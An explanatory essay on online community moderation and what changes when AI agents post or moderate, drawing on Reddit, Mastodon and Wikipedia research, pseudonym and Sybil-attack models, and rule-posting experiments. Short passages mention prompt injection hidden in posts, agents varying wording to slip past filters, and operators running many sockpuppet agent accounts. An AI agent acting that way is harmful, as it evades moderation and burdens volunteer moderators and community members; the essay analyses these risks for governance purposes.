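# What online community moderation teaches about overseeing AI agents in public spaces

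## How online communities are moderated, and what changes when AI agents join

Moderation means setting rules for a shared online space and acting on what people post there. The space may be a forum, an encyclopedia that anyone can edit or a software project that accepts code from strangers. Many of these communities depend on members who volunteer as moderators and can remove posts, ban accounts and write local rules. Researchers have studied this work for more than two decades, nearly always assuming that a person runs each account.

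In some online communities, the members and moderators are no longer all people. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps and can act without anyone approving each one. Agents now post comments, edit articles and submit code alongside people. Language models are also used to judge whether what people write breaks a community's rules. An agent can therefore be a member who is moderated or a moderator of people, and a lesson from human communities may apply to only one of these roles.

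### Who makes the rules

Moderation is most plainly layered on Reddit, a site of more than 100,000 topic forums (subreddits). Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing under Californian law, describes a sitewide content policy that the company's safety staff enforce. Under that policy, each subreddit's moderators set and enforce their own rules. Members also do much of the moderating. They vote posts up or down, which affects how many people see them, and report posts that seem to break a rule. Rules are written statements of what a community allows. Members also enforce norms among themselves, which are shared expectations, many of them unwritten.

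Wikipedia leaves more to its members. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the servers, sets the terms of use, while volunteer editors write most of the policies on content and conduct. Almost anyone can undo another person's edit, so the first correction usually comes from an ordinary editor. Administrators, whom the editors choose from among themselves, can delete pages and block accounts.

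Mastodon, a social network, has no staff above its communities. It consists of thousands of independent servers, each with its own administrator and rules. Servers exchange messages if their administrators allow it ("federation"), and an administrator who objects to what happens on another server can cut the connection ("defederation"). This cuts off every member of the other server, including those who did nothing wrong.

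### Written rules and the size of a community

Mastodon servers set their own rules, so researchers can compare rules across communities of very different sizes. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, collected 28,910 rules in August 2024 from 6,660 servers, which ranged from one user to more than two million. A language model sorted the rules by topic, matching human labels 76% of the time.

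With each tenfold increase in users, a server had 34% more rules, which covered 23% more topics and contained 53% more words in total. The rules were also harder to read, scoring about eight points lower on the Flesch scale, where the easiest text scores 100. Connections to other servers mattered far less than the number of users. Hate speech, harassment and illegal content were the main topics of the rules on servers of every size.

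These correlations come from a single snapshot, so they do not establish that a server's rules get longer as it grows. Muralidharan and colleagues could recover old rules for only 60 servers, and most of those servers had not changed their rules from one year to the next. However, earlier studies found a similar pattern on Reddit, where a company pays for staff and tools, so size is a likelier cause than anything peculiar to Mastodon.

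Long, dense rules put off human newcomers and leave more to the moderators who interpret them. They are less of a barrier for an agent, because a language model can read even the longest rule page in seconds, but the page may not cover agents. Rules on automated tools, such as a requirement that bots get the administrator's approval, made up only about 2% of the study's tally of topics.

### One case, from post to ban

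Suppose a member advertises his own app in a subreddit that forbids self-promotion. Software checks the post first. AutoModerator, a tool that each subreddit's moderators configure, compares the text with set patterns and can remove the post or hold it for review. Reddit's spam filters also check it. If the advertisement gets past both, a member may report it. Reported and filtered items wait for a human decision on one page, the moderation queue or "modqueue".

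In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators who together covered 408 subreddits. All but four used the moderation queue, where they could approve a post, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the discussion beneath it. Most respondents regularly left the queue before deciding, to read the surrounding conversation, the author's history or earlier moderation decisions. Forty-three respondents spent one to five hours a week moderating, and fourteen spent more than twenty.

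Moderators often cannot judge a post by its words alone. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, spent two to four hours with each of 39 moderators and members from 13 communities. In one subreddit, a long-time member wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. A senior moderator did not suspect the member of planning violence, but removed the comment because the phrase had set off fights before. In another subreddit, the words "I'm a real woman" could have been a statement of identity or a jab at trans women. The moderators looked up the commenter, found activity in anti-trans forums, and removed both the comment and its author.

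After removing a post, a moderator can explain why in a reply under it or through modmail, Reddit's message channel between members and a subreddit's moderators. On a small server of the chat service Discord, Abonizio and colleagues watched a moderator take down a petition that a long-standing member had posted against the rules, then add a comment on what the rule was for. They call this kind of coaching "shepherding" and distinguish it from "shielding", the removal of harmful posts and people. Moderators chose between the two by judging intent, coaching people they thought were sincere and removing those they thought were acting in bad faith.

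If the advertisement keeps coming back, the moderator can ban the account from the subreddit. Removals, warnings and bans are all sanctions, or penalties that a community imposes for breaking a rule. The banned member can appeal through modmail to the same team that imposed the ban. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a bot that screens these appeals. It asks banned users about their past conduct and their understanding of the rules, and it forwards only the appeals of those who finish answering. Moderators still make the decision. The design relies on the effort of answering to discourage insincere appeals, but an AI agent could answer the same questions with almost no effort from anyone.

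A banned member can also skip the appeal and open a new account, which is called ban evasion. Automated defences against spam and new accounts can mistakenly punish innocent users. While Bajpai and Chandrasekharan were recruiting moderators for their survey, Reddit's spam filter quietly hid their new account because it sent so many messages. From the researchers' perspective, this was a false positive. They continued with a personal account that was more than two years old.

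Language models now also serve as AI moderators, which apply a community's rules to its members' posts by advising human moderators or by acting themselves. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Reddit's new Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post fits the intent of a rule, whereas AutoModerator matches patterns. Reddit had tried Rules Hub in more than 700 communities and was opening it to all new ones. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the study of 13 communities, built a tool that scores comments against guidelines written in ordinary language. Because of concerns about misuse in early tests, Jigsaw gave the tool to professional safety teams and not to volunteers.

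### What a posting agent consists of

OpenClaw is a free agent program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs continuously on its user's machine and sends text to a language model, often one that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI provides over the internet. OpenClaw then turns the model's output into actions such as posting a comment.

An OpenClaw agent's instructions are plain text files. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), one file holds operating rules and priorities, a second holds the agent's persona and the limits on its behaviour, and a third holds its name and self-description. Another file holds long-term memory. OpenClaw gives the model the contents of these files on every turn, so anyone who can edit the persona file can change how the agent behaves from its next message onwards.

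Memory works through the same kind of file. In the June 2026 version that *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes, the model writes, searches and rereads notes, while OpenClaw's own code controls which files go into the prompt and how much of them fits. The model's parameters do not change while the agent runs, so a moderator's warning outlasts the session only if a record of it survives and the software gives that record to the model again. The person running the agent can delete that record at any time.

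The agent also needs an account, either its own or a person's. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes agents as proxies inside the user's account that can read, fill in forms and draft messages, with authority that comes entirely from the user. Moderators looking at such an account may see a mix of what the person typed and what the program wrote, with nothing to mark which is which.

Finally, OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that by default starts a list of recurring tasks every 30 minutes. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, uses this timer. An agent joins by installing a file of instructions, which tell it to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server at each check and follow it. The agent is then meant to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post. The instructions include the line "communities need participation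 to thrive". During the study, Moltbook added a third file that limits how often agents may post and places restrictions on new agents.

### Four parties that a community can try to influence

A community can try to change an agent's behavior in four places, and the most direct is the agent itself. A rule, a warning or an explanation can alter the agent's next action if the text reaches the model. Any other text in the thread can do the same, including instructions that a hostile member hides in a post, a technique known as prompt injection.

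An agent has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it instructions and can switch it off. An operator can remember a ban and decide to act on it, though some operators will not know for days what their agent has posted.

The model provider is the company that trains and serves the language model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, calls the developer "a third person in the room" because it sets safeguards and limits that neither the user nor the person on the receiving end chose. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can also refuse a customer, but one that has released its model for download can't stop someone from using a copy.

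The host platform is the fourth. Moltbook has unusually direct control, because editing the files on its server can change what every agent that still follows them does at its next check. No forum can do that to its human members. General platforms have blunter tools. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two that Reddit set out in March 2026: a standard "App" label for automated accounts, and human verification, which checks that a person is behind an account without revealing who it is. Volunteer moderators can ask for such measures but cannot build them into the site.

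It may be unclear which of these parties is responsible for a harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers the developer, user and agent when assigning legal blame, and proposes adding the platform operator where large numbers of agents interact. An agent on such a platform may learn a harmful strategy from thousands of others, and the result may not be traceable to any one person's choice. The paper would treat a platform's decision not to moderate these exchanges as itself a safety decision.

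### Where an agent differs from a human member

Whether a finding about people also applies to AI agents depends on whom the rule or sanction affected. Removing an advertisement spares readers from seeing it, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Publicly explaining why a post was removed may teach onlookers even if the post's author never returns. Deterrence is less certain to carry over, because it requires someone who remembers the penalty and wants to avoid it.

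Because AI agents can be copied, an account is less closely tied to whoever moderators want to deter. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out that it is harder to establish who is responsible for agents because they are easy to create and cross organisational boundaries. An operator can attach a banned agent's files to a new account and lose very little, or run many copies at once as sockpuppets, accounts that pretend to be separate people. Formal models of bans depend on how hard it is to get a new identity. An operator can also keep an old account but change the model or instructions behind it overnight, so that the history moderators consult describes an agent that is no longer there.

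Moderators value coaching, but its effect is lost when the recipient forgets it. A person who has had a rule explained may still remember it a month later. An AI agent may have no record of the conversation in its next session, or it may have an exact copy, which is more than most people retain. Much of this depends on the operator's settings.

Fatigue also limits how much trouble people cause. A quarrelsome member eventually has to sleep, and a long form deters people who aren't serious. An agent doesn't tire. On OpenClaw's default timer it can return 48 times a day, and the people answering it are volunteers with jobs. The same stamina is the main attraction of an AI moderator, which can keep working through a queue that grows overnight. But if the model misreads a rule, the same mistake can recur in every community that uses it.

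The written rules an agent can read are only part of what moderators enforce. In all 13 communities studied by Abonizio and colleagues, moderators relaxed the rules at certain times or in certain places. A subreddit that banned self-promotion allowed it on "Promo Fridays", and a Discord server for people interested in UFOs kept a channel where members could insult each other for hours, though not with racist slurs. An agent that has only the written rules may stay silent where it would be welcome, and an AI moderator with the same rules may punish what the community permits. Members might then, with good reason, dispute the moderator's legitimacy, meaning its right to make decisions that go against them.

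The last difference is who bears the penalty. A ban does not in itself harm an agent, which has no free time or friendships on the forum to lose. Its operator may lose an account with years of standing, some reputation, or only the minute it takes to register again. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes two related legal aims: identifying the human responsible, so that people take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and holding agents themselves liable, for the many cases in which no human is well placed to intervene. Holding agents liable can deter harm only if the penalty changes what they do, and losing a forum account does not change an agent's behavior unless the loss enters its instructions or memory. An ordinary ban is therefore more likely to deter the operator than the agent, but moderators often do not know who the operator is.

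## What theory predicts about rules, bans and cheap identities

Banning people is only one way to keep order in an online community. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) sorts moderation into four techniques. Excluding keeps unwanted people out. Pricing requires people to spend money, time or effort to take part. Organising changes what readers see, for example by deleting, labelling or filtering posts. Norm-setting gets members to share the community's standards, so that they behave well without anyone stepping in.

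Grimmelmann, a law professor, contrasts Wikipedia with an experiment at the Los Angeles Times. In June 2005 the newspaper let any reader rewrite an editorial on the Iraq War, then closed the page within two days because people were posting pornography. Wikipedia is also open to almost anyone, but its volunteers and their automated tools undo most vandalism quickly. They don't need to know who the vandal is to do this, and vandals who get no result tend to give up.

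Organising therefore works on AI agents' posts too, though agents may give the volunteers more to undo. The other three techniques depend on who is behind the account. A price discourages only someone who minds paying it, and norms work only on members who learn them. Exclusion works only if moderators can recognise a banned person who comes back, and Grimmelmann notes that moderators of open sites often cannot tell that person from a new commenter.

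### Why free identities weaken bans

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when anyone can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name. In the model, strangers meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. After each round, some players leave and as many new ones arrive. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but they can't tell a newcomer from an existing player who has taken a new name.

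Suppose first that nobody can change names. If a player cheats, their next partner can cheat them in return, and then everyone goes back to cooperating. The cheater gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the player is likely to have left by then. Everyone cooperates with newcomers because they have done nothing wrong.

This arrangement breaks down when players can easily change names. A player can cheat, keep the extra point, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer in the next round. The punishment falls on a name that nobody uses any more, as it does when someone evades a ban by opening a new account.

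The players could instead agree that if anyone ever cheats, everyone will cheat from then on. Fear of that outcome would keep them all honest, but a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for good.

Friedman and Resnick found that a convention called "paying your dues" is more robust. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it and count as established themselves from the next round. Anyone who cheats and returns under a new name has to go through this again, which cancels the profit from cheating. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, the paper's formula requires established players to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds. Real markets have milder versions. For example, an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once.

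The dues are wasteful because they fall on honest people. Once the convention is in place, players no longer benefit from cheating and coming back under a new name, so nearly everyone with a new name is a real newcomer or a player who made a mistake. A cheated newcomer is 2 points worse off than under cooperation, while the established player is only 1 point better off. If a tenth of players leave each round, players average about 0.95 points a round, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

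Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable convention does much better than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. A new name has to be worth less than an old one, or people would cheat and return under a new name. Poor treatment is the least wasteful way to create that difference because established players benefit from it. Many communities instead restrict what new accounts can do, which takes something from newcomers without giving it to anyone else.

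In a real community, distrust can do more damage than a loss of 5%. Friedman and Resnick cite a newspaper report about an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Someone who said she was a 15-year-old girl deceived the group for months. When the parents found out, many stopped posting. The group began checking that members were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

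AI agents could make the problem worse. Operators may set up agents for short jobs and then drop them, which would increase turnover. If a quarter of the players left after each round, the average in the model would fall to about 0.86 points. Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know in advance when they will leave. An operator who sets up an agent for a one-week advertising campaign does know, so they have little reason to protect the account's reputation on the last day.

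### Fees, deposits and identities that cannot be replaced

Newcomers could pay an entry fee for each new name instead of putting up with bad treatment. Established players could then trust them straight away, because anyone who cheats and returns under a new name has to pay again. The fee wastes nothing if the community shares it among its members.

The same fee does not deter everyone equally. Friedman and Resnick imagine poor players who feel the full cost of a fee and wealthy players who feel only a hundredth of it. To stop a wealthy player from cheating for 1 point, the fee would have to exceed 100 points. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points in total, and so would not join. Similarly, a fee high enough to deter a company running agents for profit might shut out a student with one experimental agent.

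A community could ask for a deposit instead, which members lose only if they misbehave. This is easier on honest members, but someone needs the authority to decide who has misbehaved.

Friedman and Resnick preferred identifiers that people cannot replace. A trusted intermediary would give each person one identifier for a community or group of communities and refuse to issue a second. Members could still use ordinary names, but others would treat those names with suspicion. Others could trust newcomers with the special identifier from the start, because those newcomers could not get another after a ban.

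The identifier does not have to reveal who someone is. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to a sealed envelope containing a chosen pseudonym and a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks that the person has not applied before and signs the outside of the envelope. The signature copies through to the letter inside, which the person can show to the community. The intermediary knows that this person has an identifier, but not which one. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same thing, and some current human verification schemes have a similar aim.

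Someone could still get several identifiers by borrowing other people's identities. If many communities share one identifier, losing it matters more, but sharing it also connects activities that people may want to keep apart, such as an alcoholics' support group and an auction site. With AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, because one issued to an agent would be as easy to replace as the agent itself.

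### When breaking the rules pays

Simple numbers show how the cost of a new account affects deterrence. This example is an illustration and not Friedman and Resnick's model. Suppose someone gains *g* dollars in each period by breaking a rule, perhaps by posting disguised advertisements. In each period, moderators catch and ban the account with probability *p*. The rule-breaker then loses *c*, the cost of a new account, and *R*, the value of the old account's standing. It takes 1/*p* periods on average to get caught, so an account earns *g*/*p* in its lifetime. Breaking the rule pays if:

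*g*/*p* > *c* + *R*

Suppose a spammer gains 10 cents per period from an account, the chance of getting caught is 2% per period, a new account costs $1, and the banned account had no standing to lose. An account lasts 50 periods on average and earns $5, so the spammer still makes $4 after paying for a replacement, and the ban fails to deter the spam. To make the spam unprofitable, moderators would have to raise the chance of catching the account above 10% per period, or the community would have to raise the combined loss, *c* + *R*, above $5.

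Grimmelmann notes that even a one-time registration fee of $5 can deter casual troublemakers. In this example, the fee would raise the cost of a new account to $6, just enough to deter them. Standing can have the same effect, since a member who values their account at $10 would not risk it for $5. Grimmelmann similarly notes that exclusion is a meaningful penalty only for users who have invested enough in their identities.

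Paul Resnick, who co-wrote the pseudonym paper, gave related advice with Robert Kraut in their 2012 book *Building Successful Online Communities*. An unsigned outline, *OC Kraut Design Claims*, lists 33 of the book's claims about regulating behaviour. One is that bans limit the damage from a bad actor only if it is hard to use another account or if the ban is disguised. Other claims correspond to parts of the formula, since automatic detection raises *p*, benefits for long-standing accounts raise *R*, and obstacles to switching names raise *c*.

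These claims are predictions about people. In *Evidence-based social design*, a draft introduction to the book, Resnick and Kraut explain that they draw on theories from economics and psychology, which come from observation, experiments and mathematical models. A claim on the list may therefore rest on a theory about human motivation rather than a test in an online community.

An AI agent changes several numbers in the example, including the gain, *g*, which is what remains after subtracting the cost of posting. If the advertisements bring in 10 cents per period but take 12 cents' worth of a person's time, nobody will post them. If an agent can do the work for 1 cent, the operator keeps 9 cents per period, and an account earns $4.50 before moderators catch it. Cheap labour can therefore create rule-breakers that moderators would not have faced before.

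An AI agent makes a new account easier to open if the main obstacle is effort, such as filling in forms, but it doesn't lower a fee. It can also build up standing by posting harmless comments for weeks. A minimum account age still imposes a delay, but an operator can prepare many accounts in advance and let them age together. Using an agent could raise or lower the chance of getting caught. An agent that posts often gives moderators more opportunities to notice it, but it can also vary its wording to get past filters.

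As with any ban, the operator bears nearly all of these losses. An operator has no financial reason to stop an agent whose $1 account earns $5, but has good reason to watch the agent closely if it uses an account the operator built up over ten years. Two identical agents can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to deter.

A disguised ban, which lets a user keep posting but hides the posts from everyone else, might fool an agent that never checks for replies. But an operator who counts clicks on the agent's advertisements would soon notice.

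### Many accounts at once

An operator can also run many accounts at the same time. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, named this kind of forgery. It describes peer-to-peer networks, which may store copies of a file on several computers in case one fails or misbehaves. The copies offer no protection if those computers are really one computer using several names. An online community has the same weakness when it counts votes or reports, because it assumes that ten votes come from ten people.

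Douceur asked whether a network could detect false identities without a central authority to vouch for the real ones. The network could make each identity prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle. But an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and pass as any number of participants.

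Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If three accepted identities are enough to admit another, three conspirators can admit any number of false ones. Even one weak attacker can get several identities accepted if honest participants do their checks at different times, because each identity can pass a different group's checks and then have that group vouch for it.

Douceur concluded that a large network cannot rule out such attacks without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. All participants would need nearly equal resources, and everyone would have to test all identities at the same time. Each new identity would also need more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants in the network.

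Douceur's proof is about computers, so its result does not depend on human motives and applies directly to AI agents. A forum that makes each new account solve a puzzle or write a short essay tests resources one account at a time, so an operator with enough computing power can pass as often as needed. Requiring invitations from members is a form of vouching and has the same weakness.

An outside organization can serve as the central authority instead of the forum. Douceur points out that some networks rely on whoever allocates internet addresses, and that a seemingly unrelated change to the allocation can undermine the networks' security. Similarly, a forum that asks for a phone number depends on how easily people can get more numbers.

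Limiting everyone to one account would also affect honest users. Integrity Institute's *Limit account volume* gives several legitimate reasons for having more than one, including social media jobs and privacy for LGBTQ young people in unsupportive surroundings. A community might let people keep separate accounts but link them when someone uses one to break the rules.

Linking accounts to the same operator can matter more than catching more of them. In the earlier example, suppose an operator runs 20 accounts, each with a 2% chance of getting caught per period. If moderators ban only the account they catch, each account earns $5 on average before it is banned and costs $1 to replace. But suppose catching one account reveals the other 19, and moderators ban them all. The first catch comes after about three periods on average, when the accounts have earned about $6 in total, and replacing them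 costs $20. The ban now deters the operator, even though moderators are no better at spotting any single account.

### What Ostrom's principles assume about members

In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied how communities share a limited resource without ruining it. She examined arrangements that had lasted for generations, including those for mountain pastures in Switzerland and irrigation canals in Spain, and identified eight principles they tended to share. Grimmelmann extends this kind of analysis to online communities, where one of the scarce resources is attention. A member who posts too much makes other posts harder for readers to find, much as a farmer who takes too much water leaves less for the neighbours.

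Five of the principles are especially relevant to moderation, and each assumes something about members that may not be true of AI agents.

Under the principle of **clear boundaries**, a community knows who has a right to use the resource. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a summary of Ostrom's list, refers to these users as "individuals or households". A village can divide water fairly among its households because it can count them. A forum can count only accounts, and one operator can hold many, so an equal limit for each account would not be fair. To limit how much agents post, a community would need to set one allowance for each operator, however many agents that operator runs.

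**A say in the rules.** Most people affected by the rules can help to change them. Kraut and Resnick predict that members who influence the rules will comply with them more. Voting on rules assumes that voters have to live with the result and that each person has one vote. But an agent may have no record of the vote by the next day, and an operator with many agents could have many votes. Giving operators a say as people would make more sense, since the rules affect what they can do.

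**Monitoring.** The monitors are members themselves, or are at least partly accountable to the members. Farmers who share a canal can watch each other while they work. Online, an agent can write a post in seconds that a volunteer needs several minutes to check. AI moderators could reduce that imbalance, but members would still need a person to hold responsible for the AI's decisions.

**Graduated sanctions** match the penalty to the seriousness and context of the offence, so a first minor offence might bring only a warning. This assumes the offender remembers the warning and the community can recognise the offender next time. Kraut and Resnick predict that members will see graduated sanctions as more legitimate, which makes them more effective. But a penalty attached to an account can't hurt its owner more than abandoning the account would. If accounts are easy to replace, harsher penalties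 have little effect, because the owner can start again with a clean record. An operator with fifty agents might receive fifty first warnings for the same behaviour.

Some mild sanctions work even if the offender remembers nothing. Platformer's *Inside Discord's reform movement for banned users* describes how Discord may temporarily stop someone who posts gory images from uploading media. The same restriction would stop an agent from uploading images whether or not it knew why. The legal scholar Eric Goldman lists other alternatives to a ban, including making posts less visible and cutting off payments. Losing payments would matter to the operator, while a warning to the agent might not.

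**Easy dispute resolution.** Members can settle disagreements quickly and easily. This works if the time it takes to argue keeps people from bringing disputes they don't care about. Agents remove that limit, and volunteers would have to read every appeal. Yet Kraut and Resnick expect moderation to be more legitimate when people can argue their case, an idea researchers study as procedural justice. As a compromise, communities could let operators appeal in person but ignore appeals from their agents.

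### Whether incentives work on agents

The players in Friedman and Resnick's model cheat when they gain from it and stop when they don't. An AI agent might follow a rule that it could profitably break, because its model provider trained it to respect such rules. It might also break a rule for no benefit, because it misread the rule or was given instructions that conflict with it. Raising the price of a new account would not directly change the agent's behaviour in either case.

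But operators do respond to incentives. They can test an agent before letting it post, or approve its posts themselves, if a mistake would have serious enough consequences for them.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players sometimes cheat by mistake, and others punish them anyway, because deliberate cheats would otherwise claim to have made a mistake too. Moderators have the same problem when an operator says that an agent acted on its own. The operator may be telling the truth, but if moderators always accept that excuse, every spammer can use it. It is therefore reasonable to hold operators responsible for their agents' mistakes, though a first mistake may deserve only a mild penalty.

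This reply is convincing only if the penalty reaches the operator. Some operators will never learn that a community has banned their agent. Others may resemble the malicious players in Friedman and Resnick's model, who enjoy making things worse for others, and might welcome the attention. Communities can still limit the damage from both groups by deleting posts or restricting how often each account can post. But per-account limits are also weak when accounts are easy to create, because an operator with 20 accounts can post 20 times as much.

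## Field experiments on showing people the rules

Besides banning people who break its rules, a community can show people the rules before they post. This takes little effort, and researchers have tested it in randomised field experiments, which randomly choose which people or discussions on a live site get the message. If behaviour then differs between those that got the message and those that didn't by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

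### A message at the top of science discussions

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes a 29-day experiment on 2,190 discussions of journal articles in r/science, a subreddit that had about 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. Software pinned a message to the top of randomly chosen discussions and left the others unchanged. The wording appears in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The message began with a welcome, then listed what moderators would remove (jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice), and ended by mentioning the subreddit's 1,200 moderators.

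Matias studied people commenting in r/science for the first time and counted a comment as following the rules if moderators left it up. Moderators changed the subreddit's code to hide which discussions had the message, so that knowing couldn't affect their decisions. The measure misses any rule-breaking that moderators overlooked, and it doesn't distinguish minor violations, such as a bad joke, from serious ones, such as a threat.

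Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of staying up. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average, although some people had worried that strict rules would scare newcomers away.

The message may have improved compliance by leading people who were going to comment anyway to write something more suitable. Or it may have changed who commented, by putting off jokers and attracting people who wanted a serious discussion. Matias's software recorded only accounts that commented, so he couldn't separate these explanations.

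A change in who commented could account for the whole result. Suppose newcomers write 100 comments without the message, and 53 follow the rules. With the message they write 170, and about 104 follow the rules. If the original 100 comments stayed the same, 51 of the 70 extra comments, or 73%, would have to follow the rules. That rate seems plausible for people who joined because they liked the rules.

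In this example, moderators also have 66 comments to remove instead of 47. An earlier analysis by Matias (2016) found a similar increase in practice, with removals rising by 36% in ordinary discussions. Showing the rules can therefore improve the average comment while giving volunteer moderators more work.

The earlier analysis also included 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where a pinned message reduced newcomer comments by about 65%. This message was longer, didn't mention the number of moderators, and explained how students and academics could get a label showing their expertise. Matias suggests it may have made other people feel unwelcome or pushed the discussion further down the page. With so few sessions and a different message, the experiment can't show which.

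### Reminders without enforcement

Matias founded CivilServant, whose appeal *Reddit Mods* invited other subreddits to repeat the experiment with posted rules, because what works in one community may work differently in another.

A later experiment that similarly announced rules found no effect. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) set up six private subreddits and randomly assigned 520 people in the United States to them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. In two subreddits, the researchers asked everyone to stay civil and on topic, and turned on some of Reddit's automated moderation settings. In two others, they paid participants $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment. The remaining two subreddits had neither the moderation nor the payments.

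The civility rules didn't make comments less toxic, as measured by software, or spread participation more evenly, which payment did somewhat. The discussions were already polite, with an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rules had little room to reduce it. The experiment also tried each approach in only two subreddits, and similar groups can develop quite differently by chance, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

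Enforcement also differed from r/science, where moderators removed roughly half of newcomers' comments, which made the warning credible. Oswald and colleagues didn't remove uncivil comments, and they think doing so might have made their rules work. Their surveys also give some support to the idea that rules affect who joins. Participants who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were more likely to stay silent, so a believable promise of good moderation might encourage people like them to speak.

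General appeals to behave well have also had limited effects. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) compared seven short messages in an experiment with 4,081 people in the United States, using an imitation Facebook feed. Each message encouraged people to think about something before acting, such as what others would do, what others would approve of, or their own reputation. A control group saw no message. Everyone then scrolled through 14 posts, some harmless and some hateful, and could react, comment or share.

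None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. The message about what others would do had the largest effect on engagement with harmless posts. For every ten of the most harmless posts, the researchers' model predicts 2.77 engagements when people see this message and 1.65 when they don't. For the most harmful posts, the figures are almost identical, at 1.14 and 1.15.

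This is weaker evidence against posting rules than it may seem. Celadin and colleagues counted both angry reactions and likes as engagement, so people could have become more critical of hateful posts without changing the total. Participants were also responding to other people's posts, and no message contained a specific rule or a penalty. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that vague appeals work, but it didn't test messages like r/science's, which told people exactly what moderators would remove.

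### Advice while someone is writing

Post Guidance, a Reddit feature, makes the rules more specific still by applying them to a post as someone writes it. Moderators choose a pattern for the software to detect and a message to display when it does. For example, r/AskReddit requires every title to end with a question mark. If a title doesn't, the software can show the moderators' message explaining the problem and block the post until the user fixes it.

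Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested an early version of Post Guidance in 33 subreddits that volunteered. The team included Reddit employees. Over five weeks in summer 2023, they enrolled 97,616 people who opened the form for writing a post on Reddit's desktop site. They randomly assigned each person to get Post Guidance or not, and tracked everyone for 28 days.

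| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts stayed up. The true increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. The feature seems to have stopped many unsuitable posts and helped people fix others.

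The feature also saved moderators some work, because they spend time reviewing both AutoModerator's removals and members' reports. AutoModerator removed 35% fewer posts and comments from people who had the feature, and other members reported those people's posts 9% less often. However, the number of removals that moderators made themselves didn't change significantly.

One possible reason is that Post Guidance also helps people get around the rules. Someone who learns that a word is forbidden can disguise it with punctuation. Among people who submitted at least one post, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those who had the feature. This comparison is less reliable than the main results because it leaves out everyone who gave up before submitting, and Post Guidance affected who gave up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the feature works best on people who break rules by mistake,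 and that AutoModerator is better suited to stopping spammers, who would exploit the advice.

Posts by people with Post Guidance also received 29% more comments and 36% more upvotes. Those gains might shrink if everyone had the feature, because in the experiment these posts competed for attention with posts written without it. Newcomers and people who had recently visited the subreddit benefited about equally, so showing rules to regular members may be worthwhile too.

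### Agents that never see the rules

A posted rule can influence a person by providing information, warning of a penalty and suggesting what other members find acceptable. Psychologists call what a group finds acceptable an injunctive norm, and Matias's experiment drew on research about such norms. An AI agent can use the information, but a penalty may not deter it, and it is unclear whether other members' approval affects it as it might affect a human newcomer.

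Information about the rules helps only if it reaches the language model. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied AI services that fetch web pages to answer users' questions. They set up their own websites and recorded every request between September and November 2026. Among other things, they looked for requests for robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors may fetch from a site.

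Anthropic's software had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of the pages it fetched. Chen and colleagues saw no requests for the file from OpenAI's software and could trace none to xAI's. OpenAI says the rules in robots.txt may not apply when a person has asked for the page. The test sites allowed all automated visitors, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the services would have obeyed a ban. But if an agent's software never opens the file, the agent can't follow the instructions in it, however well the model behaves, and only the provider can fix that.

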